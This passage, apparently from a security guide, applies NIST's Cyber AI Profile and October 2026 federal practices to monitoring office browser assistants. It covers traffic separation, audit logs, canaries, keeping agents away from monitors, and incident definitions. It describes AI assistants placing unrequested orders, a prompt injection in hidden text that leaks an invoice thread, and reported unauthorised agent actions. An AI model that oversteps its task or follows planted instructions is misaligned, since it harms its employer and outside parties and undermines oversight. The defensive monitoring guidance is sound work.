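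The draft gives monitoring of outside providers a priority of 1 because many organisations depend on them for AI, but adds that the monitoring methods have not changed. This is doubtful for a cloud browser, because customers need a record of what the provider's software did in their accounts, in addition to the ordinary monitoring for outages, breaches and misuse of the provider's access. The draft's general advice for the same outcome, to log requests, responses and metadata, is more useful here.

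For DE.CM-09, Megas and colleagues call for new monitoring to track actions taken by AI, because AI can create data and run its own code. They suggest monitoring inputs for attacks and outputs for anomalies, but consider standard practices sufficient for "human initiated AI activities". A company could apply this exception too broadly. The manager asks only for a price comparison, and the assistant then initiates the order. If the company treated everything after the manager's request as human-initiated, it would exclude the actions it most needs to track, so it should apply the distinction to each action instead of the whole task.

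### Separating AI traffic from human traffic

The draft's advice on networks (DE.CM-01) is to log and monitor AI traffic separately from other traffic. If something goes wrong, Megas and colleagues write, "it is easy to identify the source as either human or AI initiated". For browser assistants, this depends on which traffic the company separates and where the browser runs:

| Traffic | Can the employer's network separate it? | Can the receiving website separate it? |
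|---|---|---|
| Between the assistant and its model | Usually, by host name | Does not receive it |
| From an assistant in the user's browser | No | Only by inference, mainly from behaviour |
| From a provider's cloud browser | Does not carry it | Usually, by network address |
| From an assistant that signs its requests | Only if a proxy decrypts the traffic | Yes, if it checks signatures |
| From a separate browser with its own proxy | Yes | Only if it knows the proxy's address |

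The second row describes several of the main products, and it is the difficult one because the assistant shares the user's cookies and device.

A log of traffic between the assistant and its model can still help rule out explanations, though the presence of traffic is much weaker evidence than its absence. If the laptop contacted no model provider in the ten minutes before the order, an assistant on that laptop probably did not place it, unless the model ran locally.

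A company can also create the separation that the draft assumes by giving assistants their own browser on a virtual machine, routing that browser through a dedicated proxy, and using separate accounts on sites that allow them. It could then identify the assistant's requests in the network log, as long as nobody used the browser by hand. Users could no longer hand over an open tab, and someone would have to manage each extra account. This may be worthwhile for banking and payroll but not for comparing paper prices. Without this setup, the assistant's own log is a better place to record who acted than the network log.

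### Four proposed Detect items for agents

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, many of them asking for more about AI agents. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for an online working session on 5 May, suggested four items for Detect:

- **Logging and auditability:** keep the prompts, retrieved content, tool calls, actions, approvals, security decisions, and identities of the user and agent.
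- **Immutable and correlated audit trails:** link an agent's actions to the requests and approvals behind them, and protect the records from tampering where appropriate.
- **Continuous monitoring and anomaly detection:** look for unusual use of permissions, token abuse, suspicious prompts, unexpected tool calls, policy violations and signs of data theft.
- **Behavioural observability:** look for departures from expected behaviour, such as an unusual sequence of actions or an unexpected increase in privileges.

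The logging item would resolve most of the uncertainty about the unrequested paper order. But it does not cover whether the receiving site accepted the action or where the assistant got each value it entered. The retrieved content would help trace those values, though somebody would have to match them by hand.

Correlated audit trails fit under DE.AE-03. If NIST adds them there, it should probably also reconsider that outcome's priority of 3 in the Secure area. The two monitoring items overlap, and both are prone to false alarms. A list of suspicious signs helps in choosing what to measure, but the essay gives no acceptable false-positive rate.

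NIST considered three ways to add material on agents. It could write a separate section, discuss agents under every outcome, or add advice only to the outcomes where agents raise distinctive problems. It preferred the third because reviewers liked the draft's existing structure and agents do not affect all outcomes equally. It also worried that a separate section would be harder to apply alongside the rest of the Profile, and that discussing agents everywhere would give them too much emphasis.

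This structure suits security teams that already work through the framework outcome by outcome. It is less convenient for someone responsible only for browser assistants, who will have to gather advice from many rows. An index or a filtered version would help that reader, and NIST could provide either without changing the structure.

NIST does not appear to have published a new draft of its Cyber AI Profile since December 2025. In mid-November 2026, the project's web page gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and linked only to the December 2025 draft.

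"SI" in the page's title stands for "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September told federal departments to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives the term the meaning US law already gives AI, so an SI system need not exceed human abilities. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December. A search for new drafts should therefore include both terms.

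### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) refers to CSF 2.0 outcomes throughout. Two of the ten practices concern detection. According to National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they include these steps:

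1. Define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions.
2. Monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, including the agent's reasoning and outputs.
3. Keep agents from reaching or interfering with monitors and logs.
4. Plant canaries that reveal when an agent has left its boundary.
5. Attack the monitors in tests, and treat an agent's output as a possible attack on them.

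The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. CISA described the focus more narrowly, as unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk, non-public systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models.

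An employer therefore should not treat it as a standard for office assistants, but several of its steps still apply. For example, Chrome's origin sets are a kind of task boundary, and fictional customer records can serve as canaries. Monitoring all four layers is harder for an employer because an AI developer controls the model and the harness during its own tests, whereas an employer usually has only the host, the network and whatever data the provider exports.

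The practices also include a channel for affected outsiders to report problems. Such a channel would be useful to ordinary employers, because a supplier who receives an odd message may have the first evidence that an assistant has gone wrong.

The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A footnote therefore counts the results of prompt injection as instructed. The agencies contrast this with the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as well as violations of security or acceptable-use policies. The definitions would probably apply as follows:

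| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant buys paper when asked only to compare prices | Yes, if significant and contrary to a limit on the task | Yes, if it breaks company policy |
| Hidden text makes the assistant send an invoice thread to a contact form | No | Yes |
| Assistant enters a customer's details on the wrong supplier's site by mistake | Yes, if significant and contrary to a limit on the task | Yes |
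| Employee tells the assistant to copy a customer list to a personal account | No | Yes |

Leaving out prompt injection makes sense for a developer that wants to know whether its own model departs from instructions, because counting hijacked agents together with overreaching ones would make that harder to measure. But an analyst often does not know the cause when an alert arrives, and may never learn it if nobody saved the web page. A company should therefore send both kinds of event to the same people and classify them later.

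The definitions also affect DE.AE-08. If the company used only the control-incident definition as its criteria, it would exclude the invoice case. If it used only the cybersecurity definition, an unwanted purchase might not count as an incident unless a policy prohibited it. The company can cover the purchase with a rule that assistants may not make payments without a person's approval. An unapproved payment would then violate policy whether the cause was overreach or planted text.

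### Whether identity logs are missing

In a TechRadar opinion article, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga objects that the four monitored layers do not include identity. The missing records include those of OAuth access grants, the identities that companies give to software, and the tokens used to call services. The co-founder argues that deployed agents act through these grants, identities and tokens, and that the records are independent evidence because the agent does not write them.

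The article also argues that the agencies paid too little attention to the organisations that agents affect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026. About half affected outside parties, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. These parties had no access to the developer's model or harness, so their own sign-in and audit logs might have been their only evidence.

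The criticism that the list of layers leaves out identity is correct, but the document does address the subject. It calls for limited access and careful management of credentials, and ExecutiveGov notes that it refers to NIST IR 8587, a report on protecting identity tokens. These references only partly answer the criticism, because preventing the theft of a token does not record how an agent used it.

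Identity logs would help less with browser assistants than the article suggests, because an assistant in the manager's browser normally uses a session that is already open. In the invoice case, the identity provider recorded one sign-in, more than an hour before the assistant opened the webmail. Identity logs are more useful when an assistant connects a new service, grants an application access or signs in to an unfamiliar account.

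The receiving site's audit log is usually stronger independent evidence, because it records orders and messages even without a new sign-in. The article also recommends collecting these logs, although its criticism of the four layers focuses on identity. Under CSF 2.0, a company could monitor sign-ins under DE.CM-03 and obtain a supplier's records under DE.CM-06, so it can add another layer without waiting for the October practices.

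### Guidance still to come

NIST has begun work on some of these gaps. NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants and sets out plans for new guidance, without deadlines. According to MeriTalk, NIST may divide its revised incident-response guide into two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Prompt injection would presumably belong in Part A and most overreach in Part B.

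ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants also recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of activity inside an AI system that network and device monitoring can miss. For a browser assistant, the most useful records would be the page content that reached the model and the commands it returned.

Researchers also know little about how well monitoring works in everyday use. NIST AI 800-4 (NIST, 2026), a report on deployed AI by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops and a literature review. It records repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods such as field studies. Browser assistants are good candidates for a field study because researchers have mostly tested detectors on simulated tasks.

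### What a claim of alignment shows

When a company or security vendor claims that its monitoring "aligns with" the Detect function, this shows at most that somebody has compared the monitoring with NIST's outcomes. The comparison is useful because it can reveal a missing log or a decision that nobody is responsible for. But the outcomes don't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of false alarms, so a detector that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still align with them.

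The claim may also cover less than a reader assumes. A Current Profile in the framework describes the outcomes an organisation is achieving "or attempting to achieve", and its scope can be limited to, for example, the finance systems. A company could truthfully describe its network monitoring as aligned with the framework while collecting nothing from its employees' assistants. The framework's four Tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, describe how rigorously an organisation manages risk and do not measure detection either.

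*CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks that CISA carried out on two critical infrastructure organisations at their request. Both had a security operations centre, a team that monitors for attacks. At one, CISA's testers broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved to other systems without the centre flagging them. At the other, the centre caught and isolated the first intrusion. Both organisations monitored their networks, so a statement that they met DE.CM-01 would not, on its own, have shown this difference.

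A useful claim names the assistants, the logs and the test results. The following example is invented:

```
Scope:        two approved assistants in managed Chrome
Excluded:     cloud browsers, personal devices
Test:         60 unrequested transfers of fictional customer data
Recorded:     51 of 60
Alerted:      44 of 60, median delay 6 minutes
False alerts: 12 a day, from about 200,000 actions
```

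Nine transfers in the test left no usable record, which is mainly a logging problem (PR.PS-04). Another seven were logged but raised no alert, so the company needs to improve its detection rules. The detection rate of 73% (95% confidence interval about 61% to 83%) applies only to transfers like those in the test. Customers should ask a vendor for comparable figures for the assistants they use, and should repeat the test after major product updates.
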